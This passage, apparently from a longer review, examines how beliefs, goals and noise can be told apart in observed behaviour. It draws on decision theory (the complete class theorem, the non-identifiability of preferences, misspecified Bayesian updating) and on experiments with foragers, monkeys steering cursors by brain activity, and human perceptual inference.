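But this calculation assumes that twice as much food is twice as good. A different forager might know the true probability but soon have enough to eat, so that ten times as much food is only twice as good. If one unit of food is worth 1 to it and a minute of waiting costs it 0.516, its thresholds are also 11 and 111, so it behaves like the optimist at every amount of food. Doubling the cost of waiting would tell them apart, because the optimist's first threshold would double to 22 and the other forager's would rise tenfold to 111. An experimenter can keep adding conditions like this, but each one separates beliefs from goals only under some assumption about the form of the goals.

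### What the complete class theorem says

The idea that any behaviour is rational under some belief often rests on the *complete class theorem*, a statistical result that goes back to Abraham Wald. It concerns a decision-maker who doesn't know which of several states the world is in, sees an observation whose probability depends on the state, and then acts. A *decision rule* δ gives an action, or a lottery over actions, for every possible observation. Its *risk* r(s, δ) is the average loss it produces when the state is s. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

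A rule is *Bayes-optimal* if there are prior probabilities w(s) for which no other rule has a lower value of

$$\sum_s w(s)\,r(s,\delta).$$

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state the basic result that if the number of states and the losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Conversely, every rule that is Bayes-optimal under a prior giving every state positive probability is admissible.

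The proof is geometric. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states. Because the decision-maker may randomise between rules, the points form a convex set, one without dents or holes. An admissible rule lies on the lower edge of this set, where a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the prior.

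Suppose the one-box forager could be in one of only two worlds, a fast one where p is 0.9 and a slow one where p is 0.5, and the food is again worth 10. Waits of four, five and six minutes are inadmissible, because a wait of three minutes earns more in both worlds. Each of the other waits is Bayes-optimal for some prior. One minute is optimal if the forager gives the fast world a probability above about 94%, two minutes if the probability is between 22% and 94%, and three minutes if it is below 22%.

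With infinitely many states, the result can fail. Suppose a statistician has to estimate an unknown mean, which could be any number, from one measurement with normally distributed error of variance 1, and the loss is the square of the mistake. Using the measurement itself as the estimate is admissible but isn't Bayes-optimal under any prior. A normal prior with mean zero and variance K shrinks the estimate to K/(K+1) of the measurement, and this fraction approaches 1 as K grows but never reaches it. Duanmu and Roy list several versions of the theorem that do hold with infinitely many states. Typically they require the set of states to be compact (for a set of numbers, closed and bounded) and the risks to change continuously with the state.

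In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) propose that people with psychiatric conditions may reason faultlessly from unusual beliefs. In support, they cite complete class theorems, which they take to suggest that any behaviour describable by a loss function is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

If the observer must use the real loss function, the theorem covers only admissible behaviour, and no prior makes it optimal for a forager to wait five minutes in the two-world example. If the observer may invent the loss function, any behaviour can be made optimal by giving a loss of zero to whatever the agent did. But then the prior explains nothing, because the loss function alone makes the behaviour optimal.

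Noisy behaviour usually fails the test as well. The Boltzmann forager with β = 1 waits four minutes or longer on about 38% of its visits. Waiting three minutes on those visits would do better in both worlds, so its behaviour isn't Bayes-optimal under any prior over the two worlds. An observer can use this to tell noise from false belief if the list of possible worlds is fixed. Adding a third world where p is 0.25 would make a four-minute wait rational, but a wait of five or six minutes would still be irrational however many values of p the list included.

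Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a suitable prior exists, not that the agent holds it or that it is the only one. For example, any probability above 94% for the fast world explains a one-minute wait equally well.

### One policy and opposite goals

Wrong beliefs are only one way an agent can fail to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cover all such failures at once by describing a person as a reward function R together with a *planner* f, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, f(R), and has to infer both R and f from it.

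Beliefs, goals and noise can't be told apart without further assumptions, because for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy is enough to prove this. Three explanations of a person's behaviour are always possible. They may want nothing and act by reflex, they may want to do exactly what they do at each moment and be perfectly rational, or they may want the opposite and be perfectly *anti-rational*, always choosing the worst action by their own standards.

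This last trick works for any explanation at all. Define the planner −f by

$$(-f)(R) = f(-R).$$

Then (−f)(−R) = f(R), so for every account of someone's goals and biases, another account with the opposite goals predicts the same behaviour. The two negations cancel in every environment, so observing the person in more tasks doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action.

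Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three trivial explanations adds only a few short instructions to the policy, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible account of a person and its opposite are about equally simple.

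Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that any account people would find sensible is much more complex than the trivial ones. One of their examples is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. One experiment used the last digits of each person's social security number. A complete planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for every kind of good, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We could not use simplicity to pick out the sensible account even if the conjecture were false, because that account would then be about as simple as its rivals.

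The claim that the accounts are "about equally simple" is open to some doubt. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a theory's probability, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter theory. A short extra instruction could therefore matter. But which account needs that instruction depends on the programming language, and the shorter account is not guaranteed to be true.

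Assuming that people optimise under a wrong model excludes the anti-rational planner, but different combinations of beliefs and goals can still explain the same behaviour. A shopper who walks through the left of two doors may want what is behind it, or she may want to avoid it and mistakenly believe that someone has swapped the rooms. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable mistake, and that no observation of behaviour can supply them. They point out that people often agree about one another's motives and errors, so people must already share some such assumptions.

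### When values depend on the state

Beliefs and goals can be impossible to tell apart even in a rational agent. Suppose a woman will pay at most £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she thinks the probability of rain is one half. But if the market where she spends her money closes when it rains, so that a pound is worth half as much to her on a wet day, she thinks the probability is two thirds, and the higher probability exactly offsets the lower value of the money.

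In general, an agent with beliefs P(s) about the state, and a utility u(a, s) that may depend on the state as well as the action, chooses the action with the highest

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

Take any other beliefs Q(s) that give each of these states some probability, and replace the utility with

$$u'(a,s) = \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(a,s).$$

Every term of the sum stays the same, so the agent with beliefs Q and utility u′ makes the same choices. Only the product of probability and utility affects behaviour. In the two-world example, the forager that waits one minute may be 94% sure of the fast world, or it may think the two worlds equally likely and care 15 times as much about what it gets in the fast one.

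Watching the agent learn from new evidence cannot reveal its original beliefs either. When the agent sees something that is three times as likely in one state as in another, Bayes' rule triples the first state's weight relative to the second under both P and Q, so the products remain proportional.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. This is often reasonable for small sums of money but less so for food, since an animal may be hungrier in the conditions that make food scarce. Choices alone can't show whether the assumption is true.

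### Biased learning as a wrong model

When an agent learns, the observer can also choose what the agent thinks its evidence means, which gives the theory another kind of freedom. Economists can describe people who learn badly in two ways. They can write down a biased *updating rule*, which gives the person's belief after each possible signal, or they can assume that the person applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong model of how signals arise. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out when the two descriptions are equivalent.

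An updating rule on its own has to meet only a mild condition for a wrong model to explain it. The person's prior must lie strictly inside the range of beliefs that the signals can lead to (with more than two states, in the relative interior of the convex hull of those beliefs). Suppose someone thinks a box is equally likely to be good or bad. If a red light raises her belief that it is good to 90% and a blue light lowers it to 40%, some wrong model can explain her updating. If both colours raised her belief, no model could, because a Bayesian's belief can't rise after every signal she thinks possible.

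Such a model also implies a *belief forecast*, the probabilities that the person gives in advance to her own later beliefs. Bohren and Hauser prove that one model can account for both an updating rule and a forecast if and only if the forecast averages to the prior and covers the same set of beliefs as the updating rule. That model is then essentially unique. If each signal z leads to a different belief h(s|z), and the person expects that belief with probability ρ(z), the model is

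$$\hat P(z\,|\,s) = \frac{h(s\,|\,z)\,\rho(z)}{w(s)},$$

where w(s) is her prior probability for state s. In the example, her forecast must satisfy 0.9ρ + 0.4(1−ρ) = 0.5, so she expects a red light 20% of the time. According to her model, red appears 36% of the time if the box is good and 4% if it is bad. If red in fact appears half the time, her beliefs average 65% instead of 50%, and she sees far more red lights than she expected.

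With a third signal, the updating rule no longer determines the model. If the three signals lead to beliefs of 90%, 50% and 10%, she may expect each of the two extreme signals 10% of the time or 40% of the time, and her beliefs average to 50% either way. An observer who knows only how she responds to signals can't tell which she expects, although the difference matters if she has to decide whether to pay for a signal before seeing it.

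Some common biases fail the condition at certain strengths. In *base-rate neglect*, people give too little weight to what they knew before. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a claim, which is odds of 9 to 1, but treats the odds as only 3 to 1 when new evidence arrives. Evidence that favours the claim by 1.5 to 1 takes her to 82%, and equally strong evidence against it takes her to 67%, so she becomes less confident either way. No wrong model of the signals can explain this if her prior is 90%. But her updating would be Bayesian if her real prior were 75%, so a theorist who may also change the prior can still fit the theory to her behaviour.

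Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, shows that beliefs like these can be rational even if the prior is fixed, because the person may expect signals that never come. In this example, she might think there is a 61% chance that a signal will prove her right. Beliefs of 82% and 67% are then rational if no such signal comes, and her expected belief is still 90%. Molavi proves that if the number of states is finite and people give each one a positive probability, Bayesian updating places no restriction on the beliefs they move to. This holds even if an observer can measure the beliefs of many identical people without error. Stricter tests exist, but they assume that people know how often each signal occurs, or at least which signals can occur.

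Consistency is therefore a weak requirement. *Rationality of Belief* describes a student who is certain that he is a supremely gifted economist. When he fails his preliminary exams, he applies Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to recognise his ideas. Most people would call him deluded, even though he may satisfy every axiom of the standard theory of rational choice.

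### The charge of telling just-so stories

Critics of Bayesian psychology call explanations of this kind *just-so stories*. They object that a theorist who already knows how people behave can adjust priors, likelihoods and goals until the behaviour looks optimal. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) discusses what people would conclude from photographs of babies in Brazil, all of them boys. The paper mentions that a theorist could posit priors and likelihoods that yield people's answers, but it puts the word "explained" in quotation marks when it does so.

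The usual defence of Bayesian models is that Bayes' rule is a framework for stating hypotheses, and that researchers should test the particular hypotheses they state in it. Similarly, observations can refute a theory of planetary motion written in calculus, but not calculus itself. This defence is right as far as it goes, but it implies that when a Bayesian model fits well, the fit is evidence for the model's particular assumptions about beliefs and goals, not for the general claim that people are rational given their beliefs.

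It is easy to calculate how much a hypothesis rules out for the one-box forager. Suppose an observer knows that each minute of waiting reduces the forager's reward by 1, and assumes in advance that the forager can be wrong only about p. If the forager waits one minute when the food is worth 10, it must believe that p is below 0.113 or above 0.887. When the food is worth 40, nearly all of those beliefs lead to a wait of one, two or six minutes. To wait three, four or five minutes, the forager would have to believe that p is between about 0.026 and 0.029. So if it waited three minutes, as the impatient forager does, the hypothesis would require a belief within that very narrow range, and the observer would have good reason to drop it.

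The charge is fair when a theorist sees the three-minute wait and then adds a new false belief to explain it. It applies less to the researchers who modelled monkeys and people catching fireflies, because they chose their list of parameters before fitting the model. But the list was long and included subjective costs as well as beliefs.

### What can break the tie

An experimenter who controls the rewards rules out many rival explanations, such as one that gives the person the opposite goal, because the person's goal is known. The experimenter can then tell that the person makes mistakes, but not which of many possible planners produces them. Control is also incomplete, because an experimenter can measure how much juice a monkey receives but not how much it dislikes waiting or moving a joystick.

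Observing an agent in several tasks can also help, as long as its beliefs and goals stay the same across them. A stricter version is to fit a model in one condition, fix all its parameters and predict what the agent will do in another. For example, an observer who has fitted both a belief of 0.9 and a waiting cost of 3 to the forager's one-minute waits can write down the predictions of two and three minutes before anyone raises the value of the food. A theorist who publishes such a prediction can't revise it later without admitting the change. The rival models must make different predictions for the new condition. If the experimenter had multiplied the value of the food and the cost of waiting by the same number, all three foragers would still have waited one minute, and a successful prediction would not have favoured any of the models.

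Brain recordings offer evidence beyond people's choices. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received a small offer of 9 to 35 pence and could accept it or wait for 80 pence, at the risk of losing both. The fitted model had three parameters: how likely a person thought each event was, how much they cared about the difference between outcomes, and how confident they were that their plan would work. People with more initial confidence waited longer. In brain scans, activity in midbrain regions that use dopamine followed the model's moment-to-moment changes in confidence.

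This supports the model to some extent, because nobody had used the scans to fit people's choices. But another quantity that rose and fell at the same moments would have matched the scans as well, so the result is useful against a rival theory only if that theory predicts a different pattern. The experiment also shows how hard it can be to distinguish belief from noise. In this model, confidence plays the role of β, so a person with little confidence chooses more randomly. Schwartenbeck and colleagues interpret this randomness as a rational response to the belief that one's plans are unreliable, whereas a theorist of noisy choice would interpret it as error. Choices alone can't show which description is better. An experimenter might find out by changing how reliable people's plans are, since a belief should respond to that change and a fixed level of noise should not.

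The most direct way to learn what people believe is to ask them. Bohren and Hauser point out that researchers can ask people for their beliefs after each signal and for their forecasts of those beliefs, and that the two together identify a single wrong model. Asking the woman with the rain ticket how likely she thinks rain is would separate her belief from her feelings about wet days, if she answers honestly and knows what she believes. Animals can't answer such questions, but an experimenter can train them to bet on their beliefs. However, a bet is another choice, and the value of the prize may again depend on the state.

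## How much human and animal error is systematic

The one-box forager that believed food came quickly made the same error on every visit, opening its box too early. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that a wrong model can also make behaviour vary, and that neuroscientists have blamed much of this variation on noise in the brain. If they are right, an experimenter who gives a subject the same task many times can't assume that only the recurring errors come from the subject's model and that the rest are noise.

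### Wrong inference that looks like noise

Suppose a birdwatcher works out where a bird is from a glimpse and a call. Both cues are right on average, but the glimpse has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the call has one of 3 metres. The best estimate weights each cue in proportion to one over its variance, so the glimpse gets a weight of 0.9 and the call 0.1. The variance of the error is then

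$$0.9^2 \times 1^2 + 0.1^2 \times 3^2 = 0.9.$$

A birdwatcher who thinks the two cues are equally reliable will simply average them, and the variance rises to

$$0.5^2 \times 1^2 + 0.5^2 \times 3^2 = 2.5.$$

Her guesses are still right on average, but each differs from the best guess by exactly 0.4(y − x), where x and y are the bird's positions according to the glimpse and the call. Anyone who knew both readings could therefore predict her mistake. Someone who only compared her guesses with the bird's true position would see scatter, and could wrongly suppose that she weights the cues correctly and then adds a random error of variance 1.6.

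Whether the birdwatcher's error is systematic therefore depends on what stays the same between repetitions. Her errors vary if the bird keeps returning to the same branch, but she would make the same mistake every time if a laboratory replayed exactly the same glimpse and call. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* makes a similar distinction between intrinsic noise and oversensitivity to particular observations, and the birdwatcher is oversensitive to the call.

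Beck and colleagues use the example of a politician who averages two opinion polls without knowing that one company asks 900 people and the other only 100. The best weights are again 0.9 and 0.1, so equal weighting makes the politician's estimate of their own popularity vary more from week to week than it should. In a second example, a simulated detector classifies a striped patch as tilted 5° one way or the other, with a little noise on each pixel. A detector designed for stripes of half the wavelength gave responses that varied 54 times as much as those of the best detector. Beck and colleagues conclude that the wrong design caused more than 98% of the variation.

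Instead of that percentage, one could equally say that pixel noise caused 100% of the variation, because without it neither detector's response would have varied at all. The wrong design amplifies the noise, and when two causes multiply, there is no unique way to divide the result between them. The simulation does show that improving the detector would help enormously even if nobody could reduce the noise.

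Another simulation compares the two causes in a network that combines sight and hearing. Each output neuron fires somewhat at random, independently of the others. With many neurons, these random errors average out, and the network's estimate becomes nearly as good as its inputs allow. But if the connections give too much weight to the less reliable sense, the estimate remains poor however many neurons the network has. The averaging is a problem for explanations that rely on noisy neurons, such as Kubanek and Snyder's, unless many neurons share the same noise.

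Beck and colleagues expect wrong inference to matter most in complex tasks. Nobody can write down an exact model of everything that a car might look like, and someone who has never heard of convertibles may not know how to classify one. Other tasks have a simple model but require a difficult calculation. A smell is roughly a sum of the smells of its ingredients, but working back from the sum to the ingredients takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible smells. Beck and colleagues call both problems "suboptimal inference", but only the person who has never heard of convertibles has a wrong model in the strict sense, while the difficulty with smells is limited computation.

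Beck and colleagues base their case on argument and simulation, and they chose how wrong to make each simulated observer, but they also propose a test. Models of how people perceive speed usually include a number for the uncertainty of the visual evidence, and researchers tend to interpret this number as noise in the brain. If it is noise, it should be the same for moving dots as for moving stripes that carry equally good information. Beck and colleagues predict that it will be much larger for dots, because they think the visual system's motion filters suit stripes better.

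### Monkeys that steered a cursor with brain activity

To measure the effect of a wrong model in a real animal, it helps to know the true task exactly and to record everything that the animal does to control it. Golub, Yu and Chase managed both in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor on a screen with the activity of their motor cortex while their arms were restrained. Every 33 milliseconds, a computer counted the spikes from about 26 neurons or small clusters of neurons in one monkey and 39 in the other. It then set the cursor's velocity to

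$$v_t = B u_t + b,$$

where u_t lists the recent spike counts. The experimenters set B and b, so they knew the true parameters of the task, which are usually the hardest thing to pin down in studies of movement. The monkeys had to reach one of 16 targets arranged in a circle. They nearly always succeeded, on average in less than a second, but on some trials the cursor took a roundabout path.

Golub and colleagues found that the monkeys' commands pointed most accurately at the target when measured from the cursor's current position. Visual information took 100 to 133 milliseconds to affect the recorded neurons, so the monkeys were evidently predicting where the cursor was. If they had relied on sight alone, they would have aimed from where it used to be.

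To find the model behind these predictions, Golub and colleagues assumed that it had the same form as the real mapping but possibly different numbers:

$$\tilde v_t = \tilde A\,\tilde v_{t-1} + \tilde B u_t + \tilde b.$$

In this account, the monkey starts from the last cursor position and velocity it has seen, uses its own recent neural commands to estimate where the cursor is now, and aims straight at the target from there. A program fits the account's parameters by estimating what the monkey was predicting at each moment, then adjusting the model so that the predicted velocities point more directly at the targets. It repeats both steps up to 5,000 times. The method uses the same logic as inverse rational control, but with neural activity in place of visible actions.

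A model with this many adjustable numbers could make almost any recording seem to point at the targets, so Golub and colleagues tested theirs on trials they hadn't used to fit it. They divided the trials into sets containing one trial for each target, fitted the model to all the sets but one, and applied it to the remaining set. For those trials, they calculated the monkey's intended movements from the last visible state of the cursor, the spike counts and the fitted model, without using the target's position. The intended movements pointed much closer to the targets than the real ones did. By this measure, the mismatch between the monkey's model and the real mapping explained 70% of the error in one monkey and 59% in the other, or about 65% overall. Some of the improvement came from the fitted model's smoothing of velocity over time. In a version without smoothing, the mismatch explained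 54% and 46% of the error in the unsmoothed commands.

A fixed wrong model can produce errors that come and go because many patterns of neural activity express the same intention. Suppose there were only two neurons, and the cursor's real speed were the sum of their spike counts. The monkey's model counts each spike from the first neuron as 1.5 and each spike from the second as 0.5. A monkey that wants a speed of 6 could use any of these patterns:

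| Spikes from the first neuron | Spikes from the second neuron | Speed the monkey expects | Real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The cursor sometimes moves at the right speed, sometimes too slowly and sometimes too fast, although the monkey's belief never changes. Similarly, the aiming errors in the experiment averaged roughly zero under the original mapping, so an experimenter who watched only the cursor would have seen noise. When Golub and colleagues gave their method the cursor's movements without the neural activity, it could no longer explain the errors.

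They also checked whether noise alone could explain the result. If neurons' errors are correlated, a search for a mapping that makes the activity look well aimed might find one that happens to cancel those errors. So they simulated monkeys that had a perfect model of the mapping, and added noise taken from the real recordings. The simulated commands were less well aimed under the extracted model than under the real mapping, the opposite of the result for the real monkeys.

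Speed provided a further check, because the method assumes nothing about how fast the monkey wants to move. According to the extracted models, before a target appeared the monkeys meant to hold the cursor steadier than they did, and after it appeared they meant to move the cursor faster than they did. Both intentions make sense in a task that requires the monkey to keep still and then reach a target within a time limit.

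In 36 sessions with one of the monkeys, Golub and colleagues then changed the mapping without warning. For some or all of the neurons, they rotated the direction of the push on the cursor by 30, 60 or 90 degrees. The cursor missed by a wide margin at first, but the errors shrank over a few hundred trials, and the model extracted from the most recent 48 trials moved towards the new mapping. When the original mapping returned, the extracted model moved back. Some mismatch remained at the end of both phases.

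A sceptic could object that the extracted model is only a better decoder. The experimenters had calibrated their mapping on about 40 trials with a fairly simple method, and a statistician with more data could probably have read the monkeys' intentions from the same neurons more accurately, whatever the monkeys believed about the cursor. Golub and colleagues' comparisons lend this some support, since several accounts of how the monkey tracks the cursor reduced the errors about equally. The best reply is that the extracted model shifted towards the new mapping after the experimenters changed it. A good decoder of fixed intentions would not be expected to do this. But the result comes from one monkey, and it shows that the extracted model contains something the monkey learned, not that all of the 65% is due to false belief.

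### Noise in the inference itself

Noise can enter a decision at three stages. *Sensory noise* affects what a person perceives, *computational noise* affects how they combine the evidence, and *response noise* affects how they turn a conclusion into an action. The Boltzmann rule is usually a model of response noise. Beck and colleagues argue that errors at the middle stage come from fixed mistakes rather than noise.

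Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task that separates the three stages. People saw a rapid sequence of 2 to 16 striped patches, called cards, and had to say which of two decks they came from. Cards in one deck mostly tilted left and cards in the other mostly tilted right, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence. Another version had three decks. The best strategy is to work out how strongly each card favours each deck, as the logarithm of a probability, and add up the results.

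Longer sequences give computational noise more chances to enter, but a person responds only once, however many cards there are. After n cards, the variance of the noise in the total evidence is therefore

$$n\,\sigma_{\text{comp}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{resp}}^2.$$

Increasing the number of cards from 2 to 16 multiplies the first term by eight and leaves the second unchanged. The variability of people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, so response noise can't be the main cause.

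Sensory noise also accumulates from card to card, so Drugowitsch and colleagues had to rule it out another way. Sensory noise alone could explain the errors only if people could barely detect a tilt of 19° with two decks and 23° with three, but eyesight should not depend on the number of decks. In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes asked only about the tilt of the last card, and people could detect a difference of about 2.4°. In a model with all three kinds of noise, the inference stage accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

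These figures do not yet distinguish a wrong model from noise, because a person who misjudges what each card implies also makes more errors with every card. So in a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues secretly showed every sequence twice, at different times. People with a fixed wrong model would make the same mistake both times, while computational noise would be different each time. If b is the part of the error that depends only on the sequence and e is the part that changes, then the correlation between the errors on the two occasions is

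$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(e)},$$

which is the share of the variance that is systematic. The researchers could observe only which deck people chose, not the size of the error in their evidence, but they could estimate the share from how often people repeated their choice.

Systematic error made up 33% of the total error with two decks and 37% with three. The rest was unstructured, and sensory and response noise together made up less than a tenth of the total. With two decks, the unstructured errors alone made people lose 29% of the information in each card.

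Drugowitsch and colleagues also identified some of the systematic errors by repeating some sequences with the cards in a different order, and others with each tilt reflected about the centre of its deck. Neither change affects the total evidence, so it should make no difference to someone who weighs the cards correctly. But people gave the same answer less often after either change. They gave too much weight to recent cards and to cards nearly vertical or horizontal. These habits accounted for 72% of the systematic part with two decks and 46% with three.

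The method counts an error as systematic only if its cause is stable, so someone whose beliefs about the decks changed during the experiment would look noisy. Drugowitsch and colleagues found about the same split between systematic error and noise for repetitions close together as for those far apart, and in the first and second halves of the experiment, so a slow drift in beliefs is unlikely to explain much of the noise. Faster changes are harder to exclude, although the researchers allowed for one, a slight tendency to choose the deck that had been correct on the previous trial.

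The gap between this one third and Golub and colleagues' 65% doesn't show that monkeys' errors are more systematic than people's, because the studies hold different things constant. The card experiment repeated the evidence on the screen. The equivalent for the monkeys would be to show the same target twice, but the neural activity would be different each time. Much of the error that Golub and colleagues attribute to a wrong model would then count as unstructured, like the birdwatcher's errors when the bird returns to the same branch. The studies also use different scales, since Golub and colleagues measured the size of aiming errors and Drugowitsch and colleagues measured variance.

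The card task was also simple, and the researchers told people what to do and showed them the correct deck after each choice. A false belief about the task was therefore less likely to cause errors than it would be in natural settings, where Beck and colleagues expect wrong inference to be the main source of error. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that people draw exact conclusions from fixed beliefs, because they often reached different conclusions from the same cards.

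### When people can see the odds

When people in an experiment must learn the odds, it is hard to separate poor reasoning from poor learning. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, avoided this problem by showing the prior on the screen. Each of 24 people saw a row of 100 dots and imagined each dot as a child standing in a courtyard. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball, and the person had to guess which child it was from where the ball landed. Long throws were less accurate than short ones. The dots formed a new pattern on every trial, such as a single cluster or two separate ones.

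With a single bell-shaped cluster, the best guess lies between the centre of the cluster and the point directly opposite the ball. The weight given to the ball follows the same formula as the weight of the evidence in Stavropoulos and colleagues' steering model, so it is one half when the children's positions and the throws are equally spread out. Someone who thinks throws are twice as inaccurate as they are would give the ball a weight of only one fifth, and so would make a systematic error, always guessing too close to the centre of the cluster.

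People used both the children's positions and the ball, but less well than they could have. They coped with two clusters about as well as with one, although earlier experiments had found that people learn two-peaked priors slowly and use them badly. Acerbi and colleagues infer that people in those experiments struggled mainly with learning the prior.

They then fitted 24 models to each person's roughly 1,200 trials. The models differed in whether the person misread the ball's position, misread the shape of the cluster, chose noisily or had occasional lapses of attention. For most people, the best model had everything except errors about the ball's position. To make choice noisy, it replaced the posterior probability of each position with

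$$P(\text{position}) \propto (\text{posterior probability})^{\kappa}.$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with the logarithm of the posterior as the value and κ in place of β. At κ = 1, people would choose each position with a probability equal to their posterior probability that it was correct. Most people's κ was above 1, so their choices were more consistent than that.

Every model also allowed for people being wrong about how accurate the throws were. When Acerbi and colleagues gave the best model the true accuracy instead, it fitted considerably worse. It also fitted much worse when they kept the false beliefs but removed the noise from the choice. Including both kinds of error therefore improved the fit, in a comparison close to the one the firefly studies lack. Predicting new trials would have been a stricter test than Acerbi and colleagues' measure of fit, which penalises models for complexity.

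A person who misreads the width of a cluster and then reasons correctly from the mistaken width is optimising under a wrong model that differs on each trial, but Acerbi and colleagues count this as noise. Their model also cannot distinguish whether the noise in people's choices arises while they weigh the evidence or when they choose. It therefore fits well with Drugowitsch and colleagues' finding that most noise is computational, but does not confirm it.

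False beliefs about a cue may also come from the story the experimenter tells. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* compares two versions of a similar task. In one, people learned that the dots on the screen were other people's guesses about where a bucket was, and in the other, that they were the tentacles of a hidden octopus. People gave less weight to the dots in the bucket version, possibly because they doubted other people's guesses. This was an error by the experimenter's calculation, but distrusting strangers' guesses is reasonable if nobody has said how good they are. The paper also suggests that people may have been "optimally lazy", departing from the best strategy only where doing so made little difference to their results.

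### People who ignore their own noise

A person can also be noisy and have a wrong model of that noise. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) showed people a ring of eight striped patches for 150 milliseconds and asked whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise from horizontal. The researchers made the task harder in two ways, which reduced accuracy by about the same amount. They made the stripes fainter, which made each patch harder to see and increased sensory noise. They also varied the tilts more widely, which left the patches easy to see but made them harder to average, increasing computational noise, which they call integration noise.

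On some trials, a letter told people in advance that one answer had a 75% chance of being correct. The less reliable a person's own impression is, the more they should rely on such a hint. Suppose the impression x averages +1 when the answer is clockwise and −1 when it is anticlockwise, with noise of variance σ². Without a hint, one should answer "clockwise" whenever x is above zero. With a hint of 3 to 1 in favour of clockwise, one should do so whenever

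$$x > -\frac{\sigma^2 \ln 3}{2}.$$

If sensory noise contributes a variance of 1 and averaging the different tilts adds another 1, the best threshold moves from −0.55 to −1.10. But someone unaware of the added noise will leave it at −0.55.

| | Similar tilts | Different tilts, aware of the noise | Different tilts, unaware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.55 | −1.10 | −0.55 |
| Size of the shift, in standard deviations of the noise | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
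| Correct answers with the hint | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Confidence after an impression of +1 without a hint | 88% | 73% | 88% |

The table shows how to recognise this kind of blindness. Relative to the noise, an aware person relies more on the hint when the tilts differ, and an unaware person relies less. When the stripes were faint, people relied more on the hint, as they should. When the tilts differed, they relied on it less than in the easy condition, and they were more confident than with faint stripes, although no more accurate.

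Reports of confidence can be unreliable, so in another experiment people could decline to answer and take a 75% chance of receiving credit instead. They should have declined whenever they thought their chance of being correct was below 75%. They chose to answer more often when the tilts differed than when the stripes were faint, even though they were equally accurate in both cases.

People usually noticed how varied the tilts were. When Herce Castañón and colleagues asked them, they answered correctly about 76% of the time, but even on those trials they relied less on the hint than they did with faint stripes. Keeping the amount of variation constant for a whole block of trials did not fix this. People also don't seem to have looked at only a few of the patches, because they were no more accurate with four than with eight.

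The researchers then estimated each person's noise from the trials without a hint and used it to predict the other trials. A model in which people ignored the noise from averaging fitted much better than one in which they fully knew about it. It also fitted better than a model in which people knew about the noise but could not tell which trials had more of it. The models had the same amount of noise and differed only in what they assumed people knew about it, so the better fit must come from assuming that people held a false belief about their noise.

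In the worked example, the noise from averaging lowers accuracy by 5.7 percentage points even for someone who allows for it. Being unaware of the noise reduces it by only another 1.2 points. On trials without a hint, being unaware doesn't lower accuracy at all, because the best threshold is zero at any level of noise. The false belief still makes the person overconfident on those trials, which matters when they have to decide whether to answer at all.

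## Whether experience corrects a wrong model

An agent with a wrong model tends to be surprised. The one-box forager that thinks food arrives with probability 0.9 per minute expects to find food on nine visits out of ten when it opens the box after one minute, but finds it on only half of them. Whether such surprises eventually correct the model depends on which hypotheses the agent is willing to consider and on how its own choices affect the evidence it sees. If they always did, any errors left in an experienced agent would be noise, and the wrong-model theory would apply only to beginners.

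### Ignorance and misspecification

Suppose the forager initially thinks p is probably near 0.9 but gives some probability to every value between 0 and 1. This forager is merely ignorant. Each visit gives it evidence about p, so after enough visits its belief settles near 0.5 and it waits three minutes. Golub and colleagues' monkeys behaved roughly like this when the experimenters changed the cursor's mapping.

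Even an ignorant agent can stay wrong if it stops collecting evidence. Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never go back, though a second visit would show them that the meal was unusual. Economists call this kind of outcome a *self-confirming equilibrium*.

More visits would not help a forager that is certain p is either 0.9 or 0.15, perhaps because it has lived in only two kinds of place. Both values are wrong, so its model is misspecified and it can only come to favour one false hypothesis over the other.

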